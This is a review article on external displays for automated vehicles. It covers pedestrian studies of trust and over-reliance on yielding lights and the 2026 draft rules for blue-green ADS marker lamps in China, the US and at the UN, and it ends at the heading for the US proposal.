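If c is 0.03 and p is 0.97, the car is waiting and the pedestrian is going. The agreement is 0.94, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the display stays off. If both values are 0.9, both are about to go, and if both are 0.1, each is waiting for the other. The agreement is only 0.18 in either case, so the car shows "WALK" if it is going to yield and "DON'T WALK" if it is not.

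In virtual reality, 32 participants met cars with this selective display, cars with no display, and cars with a display that always came on 25 metres away. The table gives the averages for a car that yielded.

| | No display | Display at 25 metres | Selective display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first look at the car to starting to cross | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Total time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
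| Self-rated attention to the surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

People crossed sooner with either display, but with the fixed-distance display they reported paying less attention to other traffic. This was dangerous because a human-driven car was coming the other way while the automated car showed "WALK". The selective display came on every time the automated car yielded, so its advantage in those cases can't have come from showing fewer messages and probably came from better timing.

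The only evidence of distraction in these runs is participants' own reports, and they spent less time looking at the automated car when it had a display. The runs in which the automated car did not yield give firmer evidence. With the fixed-distance display, participants looked at it 2.0 times on average, up from 1.55 with no display, and again rated their attention to the surroundings lower. They also left less time between themselves and the human-driven car. Half of these margins were between 1.4 and 3.8 seconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds with no display.

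The selective display came on in only 17 of the 32 runs in which the car kept going, and participants then rated their attention about as high as they did with no display. Ye and colleagues report the same percentage gains to demonstrate their testing platform, but the two papers share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Do cars need displays at all?

De Winter and Dodou ask in their subtitle whether displays are a "gimmick or necessity". Those who doubt the need for them point out that pedestrians already manage by watching how vehicles move, and often can't see the driver's eyes because of darkness, glare or sunglasses. A display, they argue, therefore replaces a cue that pedestrians seldom had. Another objection is the number of designs, since pedestrians can't be expected to learn dozens of separate codes. De Winter and Dodou also raise the possibility that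 researchers have been showing off their creativity without a real problem to solve.

The best evidence for doubting that these displays help comes from tests outside the laboratory. Cefkin and colleagues (2019) drove a car with a light strip through busy city traffic, and pedestrians often didn't notice the strip. Shutko and colleagues (2018) found that pedestrians in real traffic didn't look at a supposedly automated car more often when it had a display. In a field experiment by Clamann and colleagues (2017), 76% of the 50 participants said they had seen the display, but only 12% said it had influenced their decision to cross.

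According to Tran and colleagues, Rouchitsas and Alm reviewed the methods used in this research and found that virtual reality studies tend to show clear benefits, while studies with physical prototypes give more mixed results. A virtual street usually has far fewer things competing for a pedestrian's attention, and participants often know that they are there to look at cars. The gains of a second or more in the experiments above may therefore shrink on a real street.

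One argument for displays is that people also misread movement. Habibovic and Davidsson (2012) analysed 56 crashes at European junctions in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. In 36, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them and would make allowances. More expressive movement doesn't always solve this. Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. Few understood the signal, and many thought that the car was steering around them or that somebody had made a mistake.

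Research on eye contact suggests that a display might help most when a car is slowing down or waiting. Onkhar and colleagues (2022) had people watch an approaching car and hold down a key whenever they thought it was safe to cross. Eye contact from the driver made people considerably more willing to cross in these situations, but it made no difference when the car was far away. Nobody wanted to cross in front of a car that was pulling off, even when the driver looked at them. A slow car isn't an obvious threat, but it is still moving fast enough to leave some doubt about whether it will stop, and a display could settle that doubt when there is no driver.

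Both sides can therefore be right about different encounters. A display adds little when a car is far off or clearly braking for a zebra crossing. It can help more in a car park, in a narrow street where two vehicles can't pass, or at a junction where everyone is waiting for someone else to go first. Researchers have studied some of these places less than ordinary roads. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, Brill, Payre and colleagues (2023) found too little research on streets that vehicles and pedestrians share, where people need to communicate differently.

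Many people also say they want displays, even ones that may do little to help them decide when to cross. In a trial of an automated shuttle in mixed traffic by Forke and colleagues (2021), 17 of 30 pedestrians called its external signals necessary and 8 called them helpful, but only 16 said the signals had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. Most of the pedestrians who had missed Cefkin and colleagues' light strip still liked the idea of it.

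Familiarity could change this. Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. Staff who worked around them reported good experiences more often than bad ones and saw the lights as a way to predict what a vehicle would do. But airport staff, unlike most bystanders, meet the same vehicles every day.

### Robots and drones

A car has a lane, a front and brake lights that everyone knows. A robot in a corridor may pass a person on either side, and there is no equivalent of the rules of the road to settle which. Fernandez and colleagues (2018) tested a mobile robot that met people in a hallway and used lights like a car's turn indicators to show which way it was about to move. They found that people didn't readily understand the signal. The lights worked much better if the person had already seen the robot signal and then make the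 turn, because this taught them what the signal meant without anyone having to explain it.

Turn indicators that people understand on a car can mean very little to them on a robot, because people recognise an indicator partly by its place on a familiar vehicle. A delivery robot could show people what its lights mean by signalling at every turn, even when nobody is in its way. This would come too late for someone who first meets the robot as it turns towards them.

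Drones are harder to predict because many can fly in any direction without first turning to face it. Szafir and colleagues (2015) put a ring of lights around a drone to show where it was about to go. They tried several patterns, including one modelled on a car's indicators and another on how people look where they are going. Most of the patterns helped viewers predict the drone's flight more quickly and accurately than they could without lights. A ring suits a machine with no obvious front because people can see it from any side.

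Researchers have studied external displays on robots far less than on cars. Of the publications that Tran and colleagues analysed, 407 dealt with passenger cars, 28 with vehicles that carry goods, which include trucks, vans and delivery robots, and 5 with other specialised machines, mostly robots in confined settings.

### What robotaxis show now

Very few of the designs are in use on public roads. In the United States, Waymo has used a roof display and spoken alerts that describe what is happening but don't tell pedestrians to walk. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps, but these show that the car is driving itself, not what it will do next. According to Tran and colleagues, most of the automated vehicles publicly documented as operating in China appear to have no special external display, so people there have to judge what the vehicles will do from their movement and ordinary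 lamps.

Tran and colleagues attribute these differences to individual companies making their own decisions without a coordinated standard. A pedestrian who has learned to read Waymo's shifting rectangles may not find them on another company's car.

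## When people trust the display too much

Once people learn what a display means, they may start to rely on it too much. Researchers distinguish this over-reliance, a behavior, from over-trust, the attitude behind it. A pedestrian over-trusts a light that signals a car is yielding by believing it is never wrong, and over-relies on it by stepping into the road without checking that the car is slowing down. In some experiments, researchers only ask people how much they trust a display, while in others they record whether people step into the road, which is much better evidence of danger.

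The light a pedestrian relies on may wrongly signal that the car will stop, or it may be correct but meant for somebody further along the road. The pedestrian can't tell which, because in both cases the light comes on and the car doesn't stop for them.

### A light that failed after working 18 times

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested whether people who were used to a reliable light would still follow it when the car kept going. Their 60 participants were students and staff at the University of Leeds, aged 18 to 35. Each made 50 crossings in a walk-in simulator that showed a one-lane street around them. In every trial, a car came round a blind bend at 48 kilometres an hour, and the participant walked up to the kerb and decided whether to cross.

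The car had a thick white band of light that pulsed when the car was yielding. The researchers had brightened the band because people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it. The consent form explained that a lit band meant the car was yielding and that a car with an unlit band might or might not yield. The instructions also told participants to base their decisions on how the car behaved.

The trials came in blocks of 12. In each block the car yielded eight times, six of them with the light on, and drove past at full speed four times with the light off. By the end of the third block, participants had seen the light 18 times, not counting practice, and the car had yielded every time. In trial 37 the light came on but the car kept going at full speed. Another normal block followed, and then a second failure in trial 50.

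Before the first failure, people stepped out earlier in front of a yielding car when the light was on, felt less at risk and trusted the car more. They also stepped out sooner as the blocks went on.

When the light malfunctioned and came on although the car wasn't slowing, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis were on the road as the car passed. That is 36% (35% in the paper's summary), but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half. Almost everyone had stopped at the kerb first. Some then set off as soon as the light came on, and a few of these noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. Others were more than a metre into the road when the car hit them. The car was 38 metres away when the light came on and took 2.8 seconds to arrive, about as long as a person needs to walk across the lane.

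The same people had rarely made this mistake without the light. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past unlit, only four people were ever on the road as it passed. The car moved the same way in both cases, so the light is the most likely reason for the difference.

### What the two groups can show

Kaleefathullah and colleagues also split the participants into two groups. For one, the light came on a second before the car started braking, and for the other, a second after. They expected the early light to be more dangerous, because people who used it had to trust it before they could see the car braking.

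At the first failure, almost the same share of each group was on the road, with 10 of the 28 people used to the early light and 9 of the 25 used to the late one. With groups this small, the real difference could easily be 25 percentage points in either direction. It is still striking that about a third of the late group walked out when the car was lit but moving at full speed, because they were used to seeing the light come on when the car was already slowing down. Their only other experience of it was one practice trial in which the light came on before the braking.

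At the second failure, none of the 28 people used to the early light were on the road, compared with 5 of the 25 used to the late one. The researchers had expected the opposite. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait and check for braking, because the early light gave them time to do so. People used to the late light may have had too little time to check for braking and still benefit from the light. The early-light group entered the road later after the first failure, which fits this explanation, but the researchers want the effect replicated.

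The groups differed only in when the light came on, so comparing them can't show that 18 correct displays caused the over-reliance. Nobody experienced a failure in the first trial. Everyone had read that the light meant the car was yielding, so they might have followed it just as readily then.

### How quickly trust comes back

During the failures, participants' trust fell to around 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and their sense of risk rose to about 8. Both had mostly returned to their earlier levels by the next trial, although participants who were used to the early light remained a little more wary.

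*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) had reported much the same recovery in a smaller virtual-reality experiment. Each of the 18 participants met a car 12 times. The car displayed a green walking person if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth encounter. Their ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all dropped sharply in that encounter and recovered in the next. At the end, only two of the nine said the car had not behaved as they expected.

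In Holländer and colleagues' study, the group that saw the malfunction gave higher safety and confidence ratings over the whole session than the group that saw only correct displays. Its safety ratings averaged 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.88. The researchers took these differences as evidence of how much one malfunction matters, but the comparison can't show that a malfunction lowers confidence. The dip in the ninth trial is better evidence of that.

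Nobody in this experiment walked out in front of a moving car because of a wrong display. This seems to conflict with the results from Leeds, but only four or five people can have seen the dangerous error, a green person on a car that kept driving. Even if each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them did. The rest of those shown a wrong display saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and they all waited in front of it. They too followed the display rather than the car's movement, but they lost only time.

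Repeated failures lower trust more. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car in a car park. A light in its windscreen was steady while the car was driving itself and swept from side to side when it was yielding. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the light averaged 4.75 at the start and rose to 5.32 after 18 correct displays. After 18 more, six of which were wrong, it fell to 4.04, below where it had started. People rated their trust only at the end of each set, so the ratings don't show how long the loss would last.

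The 17 older participants, aged 65 to 77, trusted the light more than the 19 younger ones, with averages of 5.17 and 4.29. They also felt safer. Trust fell in both age groups by amounts that didn't differ reliably, but the younger participants' ratings of the light's usefulness fell further. Hensch and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people were less sensitive to the failures of an automated decision aid. This is a concern because older pedestrians are over-represented among those severely injured in accidents. But the participants pressed a key in front of a monitor, and when the light wrongly signalled that they could cross, the car drove straight past without entering their path. The ratings therefore don't establish that older people would step out more often in front of a car that wasn't stopping.

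### When the light contradicts the movement

A pedestrian who sees a yielding light on a car that isn't slowing has to choose between trusting the light and trusting the car's movement. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, expected people to go by the movement. They showed 149 people online videos of a car and a bus approaching through a space shared by vehicles and pedestrians. Each vehicle had no light, a steady light that showed it was automated, or a pulsing light that meant it would yield. In some videos the light pulsed but the vehicle kept going at 30 kilometres an hour.

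In a study by Lau and colleagues, people rated a vehicle that wasn't yielding as safer when its light pulsed than when the light was steady or absent. They had been given short tutorials on the lights and had nothing else to pay attention to. The study excluded 29 people who hadn't noticed any changes in how the vehicles moved or weren't sure whether they had. That makes sense in a study of movement, but those people would probably depend most on a light.

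Lau and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dey and colleagues (2020) in which people went mainly by the car's movement when the display contradicted it. The results from Leeds are compatible with this, even though a large minority there did the opposite. At the first failure, nearly two-thirds of the participants were not on the road when the car arrived, so most people either gave the movement enough weight to stay safe or stepped back in time.

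Lau and colleagues explain the minority's behaviour with the theory, from the psychology of persuasion, that people either weigh all the information they have or go by one simple cue that stands out. A pulsing light stands out, but slowing down is harder to see because a pedestrian has to watch the car for a while to notice its speed changing.

### A car that slows down for something else

The display in these experiments failed because it was false. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a car really is slowing down, but not for the pedestrian. Thirty people in virtual reality stood beside a one-lane road. Two cars were waiting at a red light to their left, and two more approached from the right. Participants could cross in the gap between the two approaching cars. The first of these always drove past and joined the queue.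 The second slowed down either to yield to the participant or to join the queue.

The two manoeuvres are hard to tell apart at first. Both began with the car 40 metres from the participant and travelling at 48 kilometres an hour. The car braked at 2.43 metres per second squared if it was yielding and at 1.52 if it was joining the queue. After one second, the yielding car was doing about 39 kilometres an hour and the other about 43, and after two seconds they were doing about 31 and 37. The yielding car then stopped three metres short of the participant, and the other passed at about 27 kilometres an hour.

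Each participant made 30 crossings with no display, 30 with a slowly pulsing light band and 30 with headlights that flashed three times. The car yielded in 24 of each 30 and joined the queue in the other 6. The display came on whenever the car started to brake, whatever the reason, and nobody told participants what it meant. The table covers the 29 people whose results the researchers kept. Its first two rows show how often people set off while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when it was least clear whether it would yield.

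| | No display | Pulsing light band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off, car yielding | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Set off, car joining the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |
| Collisions in 174 queue trials | 2 | 1 | 11 |

People could tell to some extent from the car's movement whether it was yielding, since they set off at least about twice as often when it was. Flashing headlights made them more willing to go whether or not the car was yielding, and 11 of the 14 collisions happened when the headlights flashed. Only five people were involved in the collisions, so the collision figures may partly reflect a few individuals' habits.

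British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let somebody go, although the Highway Code doesn't accept the flash as a signal for this. The light band was unfamiliar and had little effect. Lee and colleagues point out that the Leeds participants did over-rely on an unfamiliar light band once they had read what it meant. People seem to need to understand a signal, through experience or instructions, before they can depend on it too much. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the displays people understand best may also be the ones they are most likely to follow into danger. The headlights were also visible from further away than the light band, but an earlier experiment by the same group suggested that visibility was not the only reason people responded to them.

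Participants did become more careful, and 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two blocks of the experiment. With the headlights, people gradually waited longer before crossing in front of a yielding car. When the car was joining the queue, they learned to cross at once or stay where they were. Lee and colleagues cite a similar contrast between countries from Sheppard and colleagues (2023), who found that British drivers relied heavily on turn indicators, while drivers in Malaysia, where indicators are less reliable, relied more on other drivers' movements.

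In both cases, people had plenty of errors to learn from. One in five displays in the experiment came from a car that wasn't yielding to the participant. A display on a public road would need to be wrong far less often, so people would have much less chance to learn from its errors.

### Why rare failures teach little caution

Suppose that 60% of automated cars yield to a waiting pedestrian. The yielding light comes on 98% of the time when a car yields and, by mistake, 1% of the time when it doesn't. In 1,000 encounters, 600 cars yield, and 588 of them show the light. Of the 400 that don't yield, 4 show it. Pedestrians therefore see the light 592 times, and it is wrong in 4 of them, or about 0.7%.

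The probability that a lit display is correct is 588/592, or 0.9932. If errors are independent, about 71% of people (0.9932^50) will have seen no errors after 50 lit displays. It takes more than 100 lit displays for a person to have an even chance of seeing an error.

The result depends on how often cars yield, even if the light itself stays exactly the same.

| Share of cars that yield | Share of lit displays that are wrong | People who see no error in 50 lit displays |
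|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 60% | 0.7% | 71% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 94% |

Where cars nearly always yield, a lit display is almost always right. People there have the most reason to trust it, but they also have the least chance to learn what happens when it is wrong, because hardly any of them ever see it fail.

An unbroken run of correct displays is also weak evidence that the light is reliable. If it were wrong 5% of the time, about 8% of people would see no error in 50 displays. Each correct display also rewards pedestrians who don't check the car, because they cross a little sooner and nothing happens. Nearly nine in ten people would see at least 18 correct displays in a row at some point in those 50, which is as many as the Leeds participants had seen before a third of them stepped into the road.

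Seeing the display make an error may do little to reduce overtrust. In the experiments with a single failure, trust recovered within one trial, and most of Holländer and colleagues' participants who had seen an error still said the car had behaved as they expected. A pedestrian might also assume the signal was meant for somebody else.

If automated cars in a city lit their displays for pedestrians 100,000 times a day, one error in every 148 lit displays would mean about 676 false invitations daily, even though errors might seem too rare to worry any one pedestrian. Real errors would also tend to cluster, for instance at a junction where a wall blocks the sensors or after a faulty software update. Some people would then see several in a week and most would see none, so mainly those near the fault would learn caution from experience.

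The calculation leaves out displays that are correct but meant for someone else. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the 588 correct displays are meant for another pedestrian or for traffic further on. About 29 more displays could then mislead the person watching, bringing the total to 33 of the 592, or 5.6%. Eliminating every technical error would remove only 4 of the 33. On a busy street, the actual share of correct displays meant for someone else could be higher or lower than 5%.

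### Are people more careless in a simulator?

Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may take risks they would avoid on a street, and some clearly did. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding, one of them in 17 of 18 trials. Lee and colleagues excluded a participant whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which it was joining the queue. The Leeds simulator also had no sound, so participants couldn't hear whether the car was slowing down.

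The 36% from Leeds is therefore not an estimate of how many people would walk out on a real street. But carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the same people in the same simulator almost never stood in front of a car whose light was off. The results were also generally the same when the seven excluded people were included. The remaining participants rated the failures as risky, which suggests they didn't treat them as a game.

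Simulators may also make people more careful than they would be on a real street. The Leeds participants had one car and one lane to watch, and they knew from practice that some cars wouldn't stop. A pedestrian on a real street may be looking at a phone, talking to a friend or watching traffic in another lane. But Kaleefathullah and colleagues note that untrained people in real traffic might overlook a light, and so neither benefit from it nor rely on it too much. They also expect automatic emergency braking, which the simulated car didn't use, to prevent or soften some collisions.

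*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking to investigate how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on streets with several lanes, but again in virtual reality. A direct test on a real road would mean driving at a pedestrian with the yielding light on and not stopping, which no researcher could responsibly do. Operators could instead search their own records for encounters in which a car turned on its yielding light and then drove on, and check what the people nearby did.

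### Teaching people what the light doesn't mean

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a yielding light may be meant for somebody else. Holländer and colleagues also want pedestrians trained, and they want manufacturers to agree on a common design so that pedestrians have less to learn. Neither group tested whether the training works.

In the Leeds experiment, a third of participants followed the light even though they had been told to go by the car's behaviour. But they had also read that a lit band meant the car was yielding, with no warning that it could fail. "This car is giving way to someone" would have been a more accurate explanation, and it might have encouraged people to check who the car was yielding to.

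Experiencing one frightening failure made people more cautious than the instructions did. Among those used to the early light, ten were on the road at the first failure and none at the second. A road-safety course could stage such a failure in a simulator, but the course wouldn't reach most bystanders, including visitors and young children, and the effect of a single lesson might fade during months of correct displays.

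### Lighting up only when the car is braking

Manufacturers could instead wire the light so that it can't come on unless the car is braking. This would have prevented both failures in the Leeds study, where the light came on while the car was travelling at full speed. People used to a light that followed the braking did no better at the first failure and worse at the second, but that comparison tested their habits, not the wiring.

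In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, both displays came on only when the car started to brake, yet the flashing headlights still led people into the path of a car that was slowing for a queue. To avoid this, the light would have to stay off until the car was committed to stopping short of the pedestrian. By then, the car's movement would already have removed much of the pedestrian's doubt. The Leeds participants entered the road later with the late light than with the early one, so delaying the light reduces its benefit as well as its risk.

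### Making the movement easy to check

A car can also support its light's message by braking early and clearly enough for pedestrians to check the light against the car's movement. Dey and colleagues found that steady braking at 2.4 metres per second squared, starting 45 metres from the pedestrian and ending 5 metres away, could improve safety when combined with a display. Ye and colleagues cite more recent evidence that a message that contradicts a car's movement adds uncertainty and can lead pedestrians to make worse decisions.

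This protects people only if they look at both the light and the car's movement. When the two almost always agree, a pedestrian can manage by watching the light alone, and the habit has no consequences until they disagree. A better design might make the disagreement more noticeable. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025), participants ranked a text display and an external speedometer as more necessary than sounds. A speedometer shows only the car's current speed, so if the car displayed a yielding message without slowing down, pedestrians could see that its speed wasn't falling. But they would have to be close enough to read the speedometer and willing to look at a second display.

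### Leaving the display off

Pedestrians would still make mistakes if cars had no external displays, because they would have to judge the same ambiguous braking with less help. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people crossed in front of the queue-joining car in 57% of trials without a display, as often as with flashing headlights. Without a display, they mostly crossed early, while the car was still far away, and there were two collisions, compared with eleven when the headlights flashed.

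Removing displays would also give up their benefits. Marcus and colleagues found that people crossed earlier and more confidently when the car had a display, and reported more trust and a better understanding of the car. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, trust averaged 3.72 with the light band and 2.97 without it. But Kaleefathullah and colleagues measured the same kind of rise, which designers usually count as a success, shortly before a third of their participants walked in front of a moving car. A trust rating alone can't show whether people trust a display too much, because that depends on how often the display is wrong and whether people still look at the car.

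Older people may be among those an external display could most easily mislead, even though they may also have the most to gain from one. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) asked 20 young and 20 elderly people to judge the safety of eight ways a car might yield, once as a pedestrian and once as a passenger. The young people gave similar judgements from both positions, but the elderly people judged the same behaviour differently from inside and outside the car. Bellet and colleagues report that elderly people benefited from an external display. In the experiment by Hensch and colleagues, older participants also trusted the light more than younger participants did.

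## Lamps that show a machine is driving

A yielding light can mislead people who act on it before checking that the car is slowing down. Regulators in China, the United States and the United Nations are drafting rules for a simpler signal, the ADS marker lamp. This blue-green exterior lamp shows only that an automated driving system (ADS) is driving the car, so it looks the same whether the car is about to stop for a pedestrian or drive past. None of these rules was final by mid-November 2026.

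### What a lit lamp means

China's draft standard defines the lamp as one that shows other road users that the vehicle's automated driving system is active, according to *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). The US proposal instead lets the lamp come on when nobody in the car has to watch the road, and requires it to go out as soon as somebody does, according to Tamindir's *Otonom Sürüşteki Otomobiller Camgöbeği Işık Yakabilecek* (2026), a Turkish account of the official notice. The notice doesn't use SAE's numbered levels, but Tamindir interprets this condition as level 3 and above.

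The two definitions could give different results when a level 3 system asks the person in the driving seat to take over. The system may still be steering, so China's lamp would stay on. A US lamp would have to go out if the request means the person should now be watching the road. A pedestrian would hardly notice the few seconds of difference, but they could matter to a police officer who has just seen the driver looking at a phone.

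A lit lamp shows only that the car is driving itself, not that it has detected a pedestrian, will give way or is safe. A car with a blocked sensor could have its lamps correctly lit while driving straight at somebody. Soha's *Mỹ, Trung Quốc xem xét chuẩn hóa đèn tín hiệu*, a Vietnamese news report, mentions a worry in the industry that people will assume a lit car has seen them and will yield. It doesn't name anyone who has this worry or give evidence that people make this assumption. Still, the mistake would be easy to make, because researchers have used similar lights to show that a vehicle is automated and that it will yield. In the videos by Lau and colleagues, a steady light had the first meaning and a pulsing light had the second.

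The lamp shows that a machine is driving, which people outside the car often wouldn't realise otherwise. In the hidden-driver study by Harkin and colleagues, few people identified the car as automated. Someone who recognises the lamp knows not to rely on a nod or a wave from the driving seat.

Police and emergency crews have more specific uses for the lamp. At level 3, a person may legally do things that would be an offence if they were driving. TechRadar's *Self-driving cars could get these turquoise taillights to warn you* reports that Mercedes-Benz wants the lamp to help officers tell whether the car is driving itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle-regulation documents, the Japanese vehicle-safety laboratory NTSEL gave the UN's lighting experts three reasons for having the lamps: social acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and clear passage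 for emergency vehicles. None of these reasons depends on pedestrians using the lamp to decide when to cross.

### Why it is blue-green, steady and automatic

Red, amber and white lamps already have meanings on a car, so the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), considers that a marker lamp in one of these colours would be ambiguous, Tamindir reports. NHTSA chose a blue-green that it calls cyan and Mercedes-Benz calls turquoise. The colour can be told apart from the blue of police lights and doesn't appear in traffic signals. It therefore has no established meaning that could confuse people, but they will have to learn what it means. Mercedes-Benz supports the lamp on condition that the public learns this before the lamp becomes common, according to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*.

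A steady light suits a message that doesn't change from moment to moment. Flashing already indicates a turn, a hazard or an emergency vehicle, and designers of external displays often use pulsing to show that a car will yield. NTSEL's proposal would allow the lamp to change brightness only to dim at night. The US proposal would also require a steady light, but NHTSA has asked for comments on whether the lamp should flash to show pedestrians that the car is about to move. If it did, one lamp would give both a status signal and an intent signal, and pedestrians would have to know which pattern meant which.

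The colour could also acquire a second meaning. In September 2026, the Korean testing institute KATRI presented the UN's lighting experts with research on messages from automated cars to pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, people preferred cyan text to symbols, and messages projected from the car cut the time they took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds. When the message said the car was yielding, everyone decided to cross. If cars used cyan both for "I am yielding" and for "software is driving", a pedestrian who had learned the first meaning might cross in front of a car showing the second.

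Automatic switching makes a lamp signal harder to fake, just as wiring a brake lamp to the brakes does. China's draft requires all the marker lamps to come on when the system takes over, stay on while it is active and go out together when it stops. Nobody could switch them by hand, so a driver reading a newspaper at the wheel couldn't use the car's own lamps to suggest that the car was driving itself. The US proposal also makes switching automatic, though NHTSA has asked whether drivers should have a manual control.

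GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, has suggested reflective markers that fold out on the sides and back of a heavy trailer when a self-driving truck is towing it. The markers need no connection to the truck's electrical system, so they would fit any trailer, but someone would have to fold them away by hand when a human driver takes over. If that person forgot, the markers would wrongly indicate to drivers behind that the truck was still driving itself for the rest of the journey.

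### From the Mercedes test to a UN draft

SAE International, the body that defines the levels of automation, has a standard for these lamps, SAE J3134. The US proposal follows it with some exceptions. SAE told the UN's lighting experts in October 2025 that it was reviewing the standard, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the standard among the papers SAE submitted to them in March 2026.

Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that it was the first carmaker allowed to use the lamps in California and Nevada. The California permit was for test cars, and the company tested five on the road over two years. The Nevada permit was for 2026 models of the EQS and S-Class that customers could buy with Drive Pilot, the company's level 3 system.

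Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in the two states, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 miles an hour. Mercedes-Benz could learn how other drivers on those roads react to the lamps, but its cars would have met few pedestrians. In January 2026 the company stopped rolling out Drive Pilot and turned to a level 2 system, which could not use the lamps under either the Chinese or the US draft.

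Many countries use the UN's rules on vehicle lighting to approve new cars. When the UN working party on lighting discussed lamps that show a machine is driving in October 2025, its chair and the experts from France, Japan and the European parts industry wanted the lamps to be visible from all round the car, for pedestrians as well as police. According to UNECE's *TF AVSR* (2025), the record of that discussion, Japan's expert pressed for the rules to be ready by mid-2026, when another working party expected to finish a UN regulation on automated driving systems. The lighting experts were still discussing a draft that November.

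In June 2026, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) set out technical specifications under which cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light vehicles would have to carry the lamps at the front and rear. Side lamps would be compulsory or optional depending on the vehicle's length. The lamps would sit at least 250 millimetres above the ground. The specifications gave these limits in candelas, which measure how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction:

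| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Front lamps | 50 to 300 cd | 10 to 125 cd |
| Rear lamps | 20 to 120 cd | 4 to 42 cd |

The ranges are wide enough that two cars could both meet the specifications and still give a pedestrian quite different amounts of warning, especially in bright sun. The light that reaches a person's eye falls with the square of the distance, so a front lamp at the daytime maximum sends as much light to a pedestrian 49 metres away as one at the minimum sends to a pedestrian 20 metres away. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the 29 metres between those distances in about two seconds.

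By September, the requirement to fit the lamps had gone. The later GTB draft, also called *ADS marker lamps* (2026), covers how the lamps must work "if fitted on a vehicle". It also contains a tentative statement that nothing prevents prohibiting their use, so a country could apparently ban them. The task force writing the rules had discussed compulsory rear lamps in March without settling all the technical issues.

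The task force scheduled its next meeting for 26 November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises the papers for it. The experts still had to agree on how the lamps should change between day and night levels, the angles from which the side lamps should be visible, and whether vehicles longer than six metres need extra ones. GTB also wanted them to take account of the brightness limits in the US proposal.

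Another open question was whether a marker lamp could replace a daytime running light, the white lamp that makes a car easier to see by day. A front marker lamp may shine at no more than 300 candelas, but a daytime running light must reach at least 400, so no lamp can meet both limits. The task force would have to change one of them or accept that a car would be dimmer from the front when it was driving itself.

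The experts also had to decide what a marker lamp should do when a turn indicator beside it is flashing. NTSEL suggested turning off the marker on that side, presumably so that people notice the indicator. A cyclist on that side might then see no marker just as a self-driving car was about to turn across their path. The US proposal avoids this by keeping the marker lamps separate from other lights and turning all the markers on and off together.

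### China and the "little blue lights"

Chinese carmakers had already put lights on the outside of cars with driver assistance. These "little blue lights" showed other road users that the assistance was on, even though a human driver still had to watch the road. In July 2026 the country's automotive standards institute warned that carmakers were misusing the lights, which could create safety risks, according to *官方定调 L2 级别智驾禁用“小蓝灯”，多家车企已于 7 月陆续收到相关消息*, a report from the technology site IT Home (IT之家).

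The authorities could act without a new rule because the lighting standard, GB 4785, already restricts the colours of exterior lamps. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) reports that passenger cars certified from 27 July 2026 could no longer have the blue lights. The ban did not remove the lights from cars already on the road.

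On 20 October the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft replacement for the lighting standard. It would let carmakers fit blue-green marker lamps at the front, rear and sides of cars with a level 3 or higher system, but not on other cars. If a car also had level 2 assistance, the lamps would have to stay off while it was using that assistance. The ministry proposed a starting date of 1 January 2028 and invited comments until 19 December 2026.

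Wang Yu, an official of a Chinese productivity association, explained the reasoning in the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) report *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026). He argued that responsibility should change when the lamp comes on, so the lamp should be used to show who is responsible, not to advertise a feature. A driver using a level 2 system is always responsible, and Wang thinks an outside light only obscures that.

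The same draft would bar lamps from displaying text, except in illuminated logos, and from forming expressive human or animal faces. This would seem to rule out the word "WALK" and the smile that de Winter and Dodou discuss, at least on anything that counts as a lamp. The draft also bars a car from lighting any lamp that the standard doesn't define while a person is driving it on a public road. It may allow other lights, such as one for yielding, once the automated system has taken over.

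### The US proposal

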